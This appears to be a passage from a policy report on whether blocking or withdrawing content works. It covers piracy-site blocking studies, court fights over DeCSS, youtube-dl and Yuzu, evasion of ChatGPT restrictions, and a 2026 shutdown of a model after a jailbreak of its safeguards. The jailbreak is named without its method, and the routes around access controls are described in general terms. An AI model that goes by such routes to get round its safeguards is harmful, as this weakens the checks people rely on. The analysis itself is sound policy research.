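Removing files one at a time has a mixed record. Danaher and colleagues cite a study by Reimers of a private company that searched for pirated e-books, had websites take them down and got them delisted from search engines. Sales of the protected titles rose by 15%. In *Clickonomics*, Lauinger, Szydlowski and colleagues (2013) studied measures against cyberlockers on a large scale and judged their overall impact "rather limited". The two results are compatible, since removal could help sales of particular books while leaving plenty of other pirated material online.

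### When closing one site was enough

The shutdown of MegafilmesHD is a partial exception to the rule that blocking a single site does not help legal services. MegafilmesHD was a Brazilian link site with a convenient Portuguese interface, about 150,000 links and 60 million visits a month. Federal police shut it down in November 2015. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) tracked 2,557 Brazilian internet users for three months before and after the shutdown. Affected users increased their visits to other link sites by 20%, consistent with the kino.to study, but they also visited Netflix 6% more often and spent 11% more time there.

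Danaher, Hersh and Smith point to the prominence of MegafilmesHD, which about 40% of their panel had used, whereas only 17% of the people in the German study had used kino.to. Income may have mattered too. Unemployed people increased their time on Netflix less than others did, and there is weaker evidence that students did too. These subgroups were small, and the researchers tested many of them, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

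The same research group also repeated its British study in India and Brazil, in a 2024 paper by Danaher, Sivan, Smith and Telang. *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, an article on the copyright news site TorrentFreak, reports the results. The table lists them alongside the earlier blocks and closures that cut off routes to files.

| Action | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to legal services |
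|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2011: kino.to closed | Many users moved to them | No clear change |
| UK, 2012: The Pirate Bay blocked | Up on torrent sites | No lasting change |
| UK, 2013: 19 sites blocked | Down on cyberlockers, no fall on torrent sites | Up 8% |
| UK, 2014: 53 sites blocked | Down | Up 7% to 12% |
| Brazil, 2015: MegafilmesHD closed | Up 20% on link sites | Up 6% (Netflix) |
| India, 2019: 380 sites blocked | No significant increase | Up 8.1% |
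| India, 2020: 173 sites blocked | No significant increase | Up 3.1% |
| Brazil, 2021: 174 sites blocked | Up | Up 5.2% |

The number of blocked sites does not predict the size of the effect very well. Blocking 19 sites in Britain helped legal services about as much as blocking 380 in India. The number of convenient routes to pirated media that remain probably matters more, and one site can be the only convenient route for many people.

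The legal services also changed. Netflix arrived in Britain in January 2012, a few months before the Pirate Bay block, and few people in the panel used paid streaming at the time. It had more British users by 2013 and dominated the Brazilian market by 2015. The British users of 2012 may have stayed with piracy partly because the legal alternatives were new to them. Aguiar and colleagues thought more Germans might have switched if licensed films had been cheaper and more widely available.

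Blocking many sites can reduce piracy without leading to much more paid viewing. Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira (2024) worked with a telecommunications company in a country that blocks piracy sites in batches, without a court order for each one. They used data on a random sample of 100,000 subscribers, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*. *Controlling digital piracy via domain name system blocks* reports a significant fall in internet traffic, which the study used as a sign of piracy. Use of the legal services in customers' subscription packages did not change significantly, though people watched slightly more television.

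### How long the effects last

Danaher and colleagues observed British users for only three months after each set of blocks, and they acknowledge that the gains might fade as people find and learn to trust other piracy sites. The kino.to results give some reason to expect this. In an earlier version of their study, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure* (2015), Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert described the fall in piracy as "short-lived". TorrentFreak mentions an Italian study of more than two dozen sites in which piracy also rose again. Danaher told TorrentFreak that longer studies are difficult because the number of people a tracking company follows without interruption falls quickly as the period gets longer.

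The effects of laws aimed at users can fade in the same way. Danaher and colleagues cite research on a Swedish law that made it easier for rights holders to take file sharers to court. Music sales rose by 36% for six months and then returned to normal when enforcement became lax.

The film industry helps fund much of this research. Carnegie Mellon University's Initiative for Digital Entertainment Analytics, which supported the British, Indian and Brazilian studies, receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association, a trade group that campaigns for site blocking. TorrentFreak puts the gifts at several million dollars since 2012 and about $1 million a year recently. Danaher says the programme guarantees researchers the right to publish whatever they find, and the team did publish its finding that the 2012 block failed to increase legal viewing. The evidence that blocks and shutdowns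 send people to legal video services comes mainly from this programme. Aguiar and colleagues and Reis and colleagues, who worked outside it, found little or no such shift. But they also studied different countries and different kinds of action, so the difference in findings does not show that the gifts affected the results.

### Live sport and lawful sites blocked by mistake

Unlike a film, a football match loses most of its value when it ends, so sports leagues want internet providers to block pirate streams while the match is on. In Spain, the football league La Liga and the telecommunications company Telefónica, which bought streaming rights, obtained a court order that requires providers to do this. France has regularly blocked pirated sports streams since 2022. Italy's system, Piracy Shield, gives providers 30 minutes to block an address that a rights holder has reported.

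Blocking this quickly leaves little time to check what else uses the address. In October 2024, Piracy Shield blocked a domain that Google Drive uses to deliver files, and people in Italy could not download their own documents for several hours. In Spain, blocks aimed at football streams have cut off unrelated websites during matches because the sites and streams shared IP addresses at Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites.

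The film studies do not count such losses. Danaher and colleagues write that they could not judge the overall effect of the British blocks on society, partly because they did not know what the blocks cost. A figure such as a 7% increase in legal streaming therefore measures only the gains from blocking.

### From films to model weights

The effort of finding and learning to use new sources should matter for models too. If a government blocks one model hub and users know another with the same files, most will probably switch, as kino.to's users did. Blocking several hubs and removing links from search results could discourage many casual users, even though every file would still exist. The effect might last only until people learned other ways to get the files.

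The film results probably apply better to blocks on hosted AI services than to blocks on weights, because someone who wants a weight file needs only one successful download. People who pirate films have to search again for each new film, and the affected British users had averaged more than six visits a month to the sites that were later blocked. Someone who uses a chatbot every day also needs a working route every day, so a slow VPN or an unreliable reseller may eventually make them give up.

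The Megaupload results are even harder to apply to removing a single model. Replacing Megaupload's collection would have meant finding and uploading 25 petabytes of data, about 16,000 times the size of Kimi K3. Bringing back one removed model takes a single upload, and some people archive models for this purpose. Closing an entire hub would be more like closing Megaupload, but it would also remove many models that nobody had complained about. Mistaken blocking would be a much larger problem than with sites devoted mainly to piracy.

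Film studios also benefit when a pirate subscribes to Netflix, a legal service that offers much of what that person wanted. Similarly, a person who downloaded a model to save money may accept a cheap hosted one if downloading becomes troublesome. But someone who wants a modified model because its safeguards have been removed has no lawful service to switch to, so making such models harder to find is less likely to change their mind.

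All these studies measure average behaviour, so they provide little evidence about the few people most determined to get a dangerous model. In the 2012 British data, the users who had relied most on The Pirate Bay also turned most to VPNs. Publicity could increase the number of people determined to get a banned model, since readers of a news report about it learn that it exists and sometimes where to look.

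## Case histories: software that courts tried to withdraw

Some copyright disputes have been over a program or key that unlocks films or games. People need to find such a file only once, as with model weights.

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bans the distribution of tools designed mainly to get past the technical locks on copyrighted works, even if some people would use the tools lawfully. A rights holder can sue whoever distributes such a tool or send a takedown notice to the site that hosts it.

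### DeCSS

Film studios began selling DVDs in 1997 and encrypted most of them with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Licensed players contained secret keys that unlocked the discs. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. They wrote DeCSS, a Windows program that saved an unencrypted copy of a film to the user's hard drive, and Johansen posted it on a website. Hundreds of other sites began posting it near the end of that year, according to *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

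The studios sent letters to many of these sites, but some refused to remove the program. In January 2000, eight studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, who had put DeCSS on the magazine's website with an article about it. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered Corley to take the program down. Corley did so but kept a list of links to other copies and urged readers to post more. By July the list had nearly 500 links, though the trial established only that some of them led to a working copy. Leon Gold, a lawyer for the studios, disputed how widely available the program was.

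Corley's side argued that an order would be futile because DeCSS was already widely available online. Kaplan replied that accepting this argument would let defendants protect themselves by encouraging others to copy a file. Corley's website was also popular, and every day it offered DeCSS, someone new might get the program there. In August 2000 Kaplan permanently banned Corley from posting DeCSS and from knowingly linking to copies in order to spread them. The Second Circuit upheld the order in November 2001, rejecting Corley's free-speech objections. On Kaplan's reasoning, a court could order a model hub to remove a file even if the court could not recall the other copies.

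Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003. The studios could not easily change DVD encryption, because a new system might have made millions of existing players obsolete. Programmers also found ways to decrypt DVDs without the key that DeCSS used. VideoLAN, the French organisation behind the VLC media player, distributes a software library that does this, so deleting every copy of DeCSS would no longer protect DVDs.

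### The AACS key

The designers of the next system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, planned for leaks by making keys replaceable. In early 2007 someone published a key that opened the discs then on sale. It was a 128-bit number, usually written as 32 characters. The body that licensed AACS sent takedown notices to websites, and on May 1 the news-sharing site Digg began deleting posts that contained the key. Users posted it so often that Digg stopped deleting the posts the same day. People also put the number on T-shirts and in songs.

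The licensing body changed the key for new discs, but hackers found the new one at about the time the discs went on sale. The first key still works on the older discs, and anyone can look it up.

Protesters could spread the AACS key easily because it was tiny. The download for Kimi K3 is almost 100 billion times as large, far too large to hide in a picture or print on a shirt. Protesters could spread a torrent's magnet link in the same way, but the link would be useless unless enough people with the file stayed online to share it.

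### youtube-dl

youtube-dl is a free program that downloads videos from YouTube and other sites. Its developers worked on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code in repositories and where anyone can make a fork, a separate copy of a repository that they can develop in their own way. In October 2020, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sent GitHub a DMCA notice. GitHub removed the main repository and several forks, as reported in TorrentFreak's *RIAA Takes Down Popular Open Source YouTube-DL Software*. It acted on the notice alone, without a court order.

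Users soon uploaded new forks to GitHub. Slashdot's *RIAA's YouTube-DL Takedown Ticks Off Developers and GitHub's CEO* quotes a report that a copy appeared in the repository where GitHub publishes the takedown notices it receives. Another user encoded the program in images on Twitter and asked people to save and repost them so that it would not depend on a single source.

GitHub restored the main repository after 24 days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had written to GitHub on the developers' behalf. EFF's *Takedown of the youtube-dl Repository* (2020) explains the mechanism that the RIAA apparently meant by YouTube's "rolling cipher". For some videos, YouTube sends the browser a small program that calculates a number, and the browser includes this number in the web address when it requests the video. youtube-dl runs the same program to get the same number.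 EFF argued that this doesn't break a lock, because YouTube gives the program to everyone who asks. DVDs, by contrast, require secret keys that only licensed manufacturers receive.

The RIAA had also complained about a file of automated tests that referred to copyrighted songs, and the developers replaced those references. GitHub (2020) then rejected the notice against the main repository and offered to restore any fork that made similar changes. In *Standing up for developers* (2020), GitHub promised to have technical and legal experts review future claims of this kind, and to leave code online when a claim was ambiguous. It also committed $1 million to a legal defence fund for developers. The RIAA's notice therefore made similar takedowns harder to obtain, at least on GitHub.

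Record companies had more success in Germany, where they sued Uberspace, which hosted youtube-dl's website. In March 2023, a Hamburg court ruled that YouTube's mechanism, though far from perfect, was enough to make average users aware that they were not supposed to download videos. Uberspace closed the site that August, according to TorrentFreak's *Youtube-dl Site Goes Offline as Hosting Provider Enforces Court-Ordered Ban*. But the code stayed online because it was on GitHub, and the site had only linked to it. By the time Uberspace lost its appeal in November 2024, the developers had a new website, also on GitHub, according to TorrentFreak's *Court Rejects Appeal of Youtube-dl Hosting Provider ‘Uberspace’*.

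Most development has since moved to yt-dlp, a fork that started in 2021. The takedown may have had little to do with the move, since GitHub restored the original before yt-dlp launched. Van der Sar reports in *IFPI Wants Open Source YouTube Downloader yt-dlp on EU Piracy Watch List* that more than 190,000 GitHub users have starred yt-dlp, making it the site's 32nd most-starred project. In September 2026, the international music industry group IFPI asked the European Commission to put yt-dlp on a piracy watch list. IFPI complained that the program's open code, many developers and wide distribution made it hard to contain or remove.

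yt-dlp's legal position in the United States is still uncertain. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* lists two 2026 cases in which federal courts let lawsuits over the rolling cipher go ahead without deciding whether it counts as a lock. The same question is central to an appeal described in TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court’s Cox Ruling Helps Its Case*. If rights holders win, GitHub may have to reconsider its 2020 decision.

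### Yuzu

Yuzu was an emulator, a program that lets one kind of machine run software written for another. It ran Nintendo Switch games on other devices, using copies of the console's secret keys to decrypt them. Nintendo sued Yuzu's developer, Tropic Haze, in February 2024. It alleged that people could play a new Zelda game on Yuzu a week and a half before its release, and that pirates had downloaded the game more than a million times before it came out. Tropic Haze agreed to pay $2.4 million one week after Nintendo sued, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nintendo Weakens Emulator Upstart Yuzu Setting Off Panic Within the Emulator Community*. Tropic Haze also agreed to stop supporting Citra, another emulator.

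The US District Court for the District of Rhode Island's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2024) banned Tropic Haze and its members from hosting, copying or distributing Yuzu or any of its source code. They had to surrender the project's domain name and, if Nintendo wished, delete every copy they controlled. The order applies to them worldwide, but to outsiders only if they act together with Tropic Haze. It did not cover a stranger who had already downloaded the code, so Nintendo would have to pursue that person separately. The judgment states that Yuzu violated the DMCA, but both sides had asked the court to issue it, so the question never went to trial.

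Yuzu's code was public, and other programmers soon made forks of it. One fork, Suyu, became popular after Yuzu closed. In August 2026, Nintendo sent GitHub seven notices that led to the removal of more than 400 repositories in a single day (Gangwar, 2026, *Nintendo just went nuclear on Switch emulators (again)*). In November, Nintendo had more than 200 Switch projects removed, again including copies of Yuzu (Parker, 2026, *Nintendo’s Latest Volley Of DMCA Takedowns Wipes Over 200 Nintendo Switch Projects*).

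GitHub's 2020 promises did not save these projects, perhaps because the Switch, like a DVD player, relies on secret keys. The August removals also show that keeping many copies on one site can give little protection. Suyu and its forks accounted for 311 of the repositories, and GitHub removed them all in response to one notice, so Nintendo needed to win only one decision in the terms of the earlier calculation.

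### Surviving copies and maintained projects

People were still posting Yuzu's code more than two years after the settlement, but its original developers are no longer allowed to work on it, and its users lost the official website where they could get a trustworthy copy. Anyone looking for Yuzu now has to choose among forks by strangers, any of which could contain malware or disappear before the next update.

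The number of forks is a poor measure of how many people are still developing the program. Making a fork on GitHub takes a few clicks, and many people never change their copy. Three hundred repositories could belong to a large community of developers, or to a handful of programmers and many people keeping backups. A researcher would need to count recent code changes and the people who made them, and ideally the program's users before and after the settlement.

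How much a project's end matters to its users depends on whether old copies keep working.

| Software | Who maintains it now? | Does an old copy still work? |
|---|---|---|
| DeCSS | Nobody needs to; other programs do the same job | Yes, on the DVDs it was written for |
| AACS key | Nobody needs to | Yes, but only on older discs |
| youtube-dl | Mostly the developers of yt-dlp | Often not, because YouTube changes its site |
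| Yuzu | Outsiders who develop forks | Yes, for games it already ran, though newer ones may need fixes |

A weight file is closer to DeCSS than to youtube-dl because it does not depend on a website that keeps changing. It needs other software to run, but that software also runs thousands of lawful models, so its developers will probably keep maintaining it. Shutting down the team behind a model would stop improved versions and safeguard fixes, but people could keep using the version they had.

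Ending the team's work can still reduce a model's use over time. The people who make new derivatives and quantized copies, write instructions and answer beginners' questions may move to a model that is still being developed. Their departure would affect ordinary users more than someone who already had the file and wanted it for one particular task.

### The selection problem

DeCSS, the AACS key and youtube-dl are famous largely because attempts to suppress them failed or caused an outcry. Programs that are withdrawn after one legal letter rarely get any attention.

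Uneven press coverage can make removal seem to fail far more often than it does. Suppose rights holders get 1,000 programs removed, of which 900 disappear for good and 100 come back. If journalists write about half of those that come back but only 1% of those that disappear, they will cover 50 failures and nine successes. A reader who saw only these stories would conclude that removal fails about 85% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

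These numbers are invented, and the real failure rate could be much higher or lower, but GitHub's description of its caseload gives some reason for caution. GitHub reported in 2020 that fewer than 2% of the DMCA takedowns it processed involved claims about circumventing locks, and that youtube-dl was unusual even among those. Most notices alleged ordinary copyright infringement. Many came from developers whose code someone had reused without the credit their licences required, and few people would protest to keep such a copy online.

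The four cases show that users can respond to a takedown by making more copies, as they did with the AACS key, and that a lawsuit can end a project within days, as it did with Yuzu. They can't show how often either happens. GitHub publishes the text of every DMCA notice it processes, so a researcher could pick several hundred at random and search for each removed program a year later. The sample would include programs that nobody had tried to save.

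## Measurements of AI services that were blocked or switched off

The piracy studies offer only indirect evidence of what happens when people lose access to a chatbot, but researchers have also studied blocked chatbots directly. They tested which AI sites a country's network blocks and looked for signs that people there used the blocked sites anyway. In China, the government blocks some foreign AI sites, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also refuse to serve users there, so the two kinds of restriction overlap.

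### Which AI sites China and Russia blocked

In *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, Berger and Shavitt (2024) tested 61 AI websites in March and April 2024. They sent each site's name to more than 850,000 DNS resolvers around the world and checked whether the address in each reply belonged to the right network. For blocked sites, Chinese resolvers often returned an address at Facebook or Dropbox.

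Berger and Shavitt queried 124,728 resolvers in mainland China and concluded that China was blocking 14 of the 61 sites. For nine of them, including ChatGPT and the model hub Hugging Face, 97% to 98% of the answers were wrong. For the other five, about 80% of the queries timed out, which they attribute to the settings of their own query system. Most of the answers they did receive were wrong, so they consider these sites probably blocked too. In Hong Kong and Macau, almost every resolver gave the correct address for ChatGPT.

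China treated similar sites differently:

| Kind of site | Blocked or probably blocked through DNS | Not blocked through DNS |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | ChatGPT, Character.AI, Meta's Llama | Claude, Google's Bard |
| Image generators | DreamStudio, Civitai, StarryAI, OpenArt | Midjourney |
| Sites for trying several models | Poe, LMSYS | Vercel |
| Study and writing help | Course Hero | Grammarly, QuillBot |

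Some of this unevenness comes from the method, which detects only DNS blocking. Berger and Shavitt compared their results with those of OONI and Censored Planet, two projects that test for several kinds of blocking. OONI found that Chinese networks blocked Bard by IP address. Censored Planet detected interference later in the connection, both with Bard and with OpenAI's main site. A site in the right-hand column may therefore have been unreachable in China. Anyone who reached Claude would still have faced Anthropic's own restrictions.

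Russia had no nationwide DNS block on any of the 61 sites. Some internet providers blocked Llama's page and Course Hero, while other large ones did not. Even within one provider, TransTeleCom, about 40% of the resolvers always blocked Llama's page, a similar share never did, and the rest blocked it some of the time.

Nearly all the queries came from cloud servers in Europe and North America, and Berger and Shavitt acknowledge that some resolvers may have been blocking those servers. The results also cover only two months of 2024, and a censor can change its list at any time.

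### ChatGPT in scientific papers

A list of blocked sites does not show how many people got around the block. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for traces of ChatGPT in preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. At first, OpenAI required new users to have an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country, and China, Russia and Iran were not permitted. If these restrictions had worked, scientists in those countries should have used ChatGPT very little.

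Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, asked ChatGPT to polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. The classifier uses four standard methods of sorting text to estimate the probability that ChatGPT altered an abstract, and flags the abstract if the average of the four estimates is above 50%.

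They then tested the classifier on abstracts it had not seen. It correctly classified about 97% of those from bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, and 94% of those from arXiv, which covers mainly computer science, physics and mathematics. A more realistic test used 70 journal articles whose authors had declared that AI helped them write, and 70 older articles from the same journals. The classifier detected nearly 99% of the declared cases, while the commercial detector GPTZero detected 24%. The classifier's error rates were no higher for abstracts from restricted countries, so it was probably not just misclassifying non-native English as ChatGPT's.

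By August 2023, the classifier was flagging 12.6% of preprints overall, including about 22% of those from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. Some of these were false alarms, since the classifier had also flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT existed.

Bao and colleagues write in their summary that use was 7.7% higher in restricted countries, but they appear to mean percentage points. Their estimate for biology and medicine is 7.7 points when they assign each preprint to its last author's country. Their main analysis counts a preprint as restricted only if all its authors were in restricted countries. By that definition, the gap from ChatGPT's release to March 2024 was 7.9 points in biology and medicine but 2.2 points on arXiv.

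The first ten weeks are a cleaner test, because ChatGPT was then the only major public chatbot. In biology and medicine, use was the same in both groups of countries. On arXiv, it was 2.1 points lower in the restricted countries, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If each preprint is assigned to the country of its first or last author instead, the gap grows to between 2.5 and 2.9 points and becomes statistically significant. The restrictions may have slowed some scientists down for a few weeks. But the classifier's false-alarm rate on arXiv was already 1.7 points lower for restricted countries before ChatGPT existed, which could account for much of the gap.

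The later results have a different problem, because Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the Chinese public at the end of August 2023. The gap had appeared by then, but legal Chinese models whose text resembles ChatGPT's may have produced some of the abstracts that the classifier flagged in later months.

A larger difficulty is that nobody can observe how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT without restrictions. Many of them write in English as a second language, so they have more to gain from a program that improves their English. If 35% of Chinese abstracts would otherwise have shown signs of ChatGPT, a figure of 22% would mean that the restrictions prevented more than a third of its use, even though China remained well ahead of countries with access.

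Bao and colleagues address this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Among these, use was about the same in restricted and unrestricted countries in the first ten weeks, and 2.2 points higher in the restricted ones over the full period. This weakens the language explanation but doesn't rule out other differences in demand. Tracking countries whose access changed would be a stronger test. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam all gained access during 2023, but more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, which never gained access.

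Bao and colleagues' data show that many scientists got around the restrictions, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that the restrictions were ineffective in science. Scientists also had an unusually easy task, since polishing an abstract takes one session with a chatbot. Someone who wants to use a chatbot all day at work needs a more reliable way around the restrictions.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

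Unlike China, Italy had a change in access. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI closed the service to visitors from Italy. OpenAI restored access on April 28, after responding to the authority's concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the public activity of more than 8,000 GitHub users to compare programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered, but this figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. These users' chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. The broader measures of output did not change significantly.

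The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant overall effect on output. Ital, however, saw a fall of about a third in users' daily chance of closing an issue, which is a bug report or a request for changes. Users with newer accounts, whom they treat as less experienced, produced slightly more during the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with its mistakes or distracting them.

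The evidence no longer supports the claim that the ban halved Italian programmers' output. Both versions also provide little evidence of how well the ban worked. If output didn't change, programmers may have found a way around the ban, or they may not have needed ChatGPT. They could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology.

The 2023 paper has more direct evidence of circumvention. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 0-to-100 scale, and the increase faded over the next three days. The number of Italians using Tor bridges rose by about 9% that week, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. Tor is a network that hides its users' IP addresses, and bridges are entry points that are harder for websites and censors to recognise. Kreitmeir and Raschky think searches fell because people had found a way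 around the ban, but some may have given up instead.

OpenAI itself closed the service in Italy, but people there could still reach it through a VPN, as they could with an ordinary network block. The model was still running for the rest of the world, and OpenAI had to decide who was in Italy from what it could see of each visitor.

### The resale market

People who cannot open an account even with a VPN can turn to resellers. According to Bao and colleagues, people began selling approved accounts and relayed access soon after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI took further steps against users in unsupported countries in July 2024, after it kept detecting API traffic from China.

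The resale trade continued to grow with newer models. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, investigated it in a May 2026 article for ChinaTalk. Chinese developers call the resellers' services "transfer stations". *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, Tom's Hardware's summary of Qian's findings, reports that the sellers advertise openly and charge as little as a tenth of Anthropic's price.

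They can charge so little partly because some use stolen credentials. Some also collect customers' questions and the model's answers and sell them as training data. Others send the questions to a cheaper model and present its answers as Claude's. This substitution makes the market hard to measure, since a count of customers would include people who paid for Claude but never reached it.

Demand for Claude in China still seems real. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code, even though Chinese companies offer capable models that anyone can download.

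AI companies are also interested in resellers because a rival can use them for distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Qian cites Anthropic's February 2026 report of a single proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, and an April White House memo that refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". If Anthropic found and closed 99% of 20,000 accounts, 200 would remain, and each could serve many customers. Closing accounts still raises the resellers' costs.

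### The shut-off of June 2026

Resellers depend on a model that is running for somebody. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its models for everybody.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The US Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
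| June 23 | A customer sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, especially in computer security, and Mythos has fewer because Anthropic meant it for organisations that defend important software. Three days after the release, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

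Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Kahn (2026) reported the shut-off in Fortune at 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the letter arrived.

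Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it, arguing that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. The White House adviser David Sacks described the block as temporary. InfoQ (2026) reported that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return as soon as possible.

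Mythos came back first, for a group that Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts at about 100 organisations. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also rejected more harmless requests. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and dealing with them, according to DW's account of a letter seen by Reuters.

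Anthropic also tested how much the jailbreak had added to what attackers could already do. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same software flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, which the order did not affect. Every model tested could also write the one working demonstration of an attack that Fable had produced. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. If the result is right, the shut-off removed the model completely but hardly reduced anyone's ability to do what had alarmed the government. Shutting off Mythos may have mattered more, because Anthropic considers it better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

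Other developers used the interruption to advertise models that Washington could not switch off. In an opinion article, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note that the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted the model as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government released an open model a day later. Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the order. Z.ai may have chosen the date or the slogan in response, but it must have trained the model before the order.

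### Whether access is an export

The government based its order on export law, which usually covers goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. Under the same rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The dispute is over whether someone who gets an answer from Fable has received controlled technology.

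Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the government's position as new in two ways. Commerce had never before treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests to Mayer Brown that Commerce lacks this power now. The bill is not conclusive evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

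Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion from the wording of the export rules. Technology counts as exported when someone "releases" it, and the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that the possibility of access alone is not a release. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, design or code.

The essay considers distillation the government's best reply. If a foreign company can use Fable's answers to build a similar model, access might amount to handing over the technology. But in a comparable case, the rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though programmers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

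The essay also discusses a suggestion by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. This argument avoids the question of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Commerce's letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have long covered software and knowledge as well as physical goods, and they exist to govern technology that is useful to both civilians and armies, such as an advanced model. On this reading, officials who feared that a jailbreak would give foreigners dangerous abilities were right to stop access before settling the technical questions.

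Even if access counts as an export, the order may have been too broad. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but required a licence for foreigners of every nationality. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on June 23, had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order on several grounds, including that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

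Commerce kept its theory when it relaxed the order. In its June 26 letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, it exempted the selected organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement and explicitly included deemed exports. Anthropic would presumably have to comply just as quickly with a second order, whatever a court decided months later.

### Who holds the weights

People in China and Italy could still find ways to reach ChatGPT because it kept running for everyone else. In June 2026, Fable 5 had no permitted users, so nobody could get access by imitating or paying one. A reseller could still have sold access to "Fable 5" that week, but the answers would have come from another model.

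The evidence that this shut-off was complete differs from the evidence on ChatGPT because it comes from Anthropic's account and the way hosting works, with no survey of users or count of traffic. It is still strong, because Anthropic and the cloud companies that offered its models controlled all the computers known to be running the weights.

If Anthropic had tried to exclude only foreigners, controlling the weights would not have been enough. It would have had to check the nationality of a vast number of users, and some who passed could have lent or sold their access. The shut-off avoided these leaks by also cutting off Americans, whom the order did not cover. Checking the roughly 100 organisations that regained Mythos 5 was much easier, though even they could have had a dishonest employee.

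The shut-off was also possible only because Anthropic had never published the weights. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish them. Governments faced that problem in early 2025, when they began to block the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had already published its model's weights.

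## A paired case: DeepSeek's blocked app and its published weights

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 both as a hosted service, through its website and API, and as weights that anyone could download (DeepSeek, 2025). Over the next two years, several governments restricted the service, while the weights kept circulating. R1 is therefore the closest thing to a controlled comparison between a hosted service and downloadable weights.

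No government appears to have ordered a model hub to remove R1, so the comparison cannot show how available the weights would have remained after an attempt to withdraw them. It shows only what happened to the published weights while regulators pursued the app.

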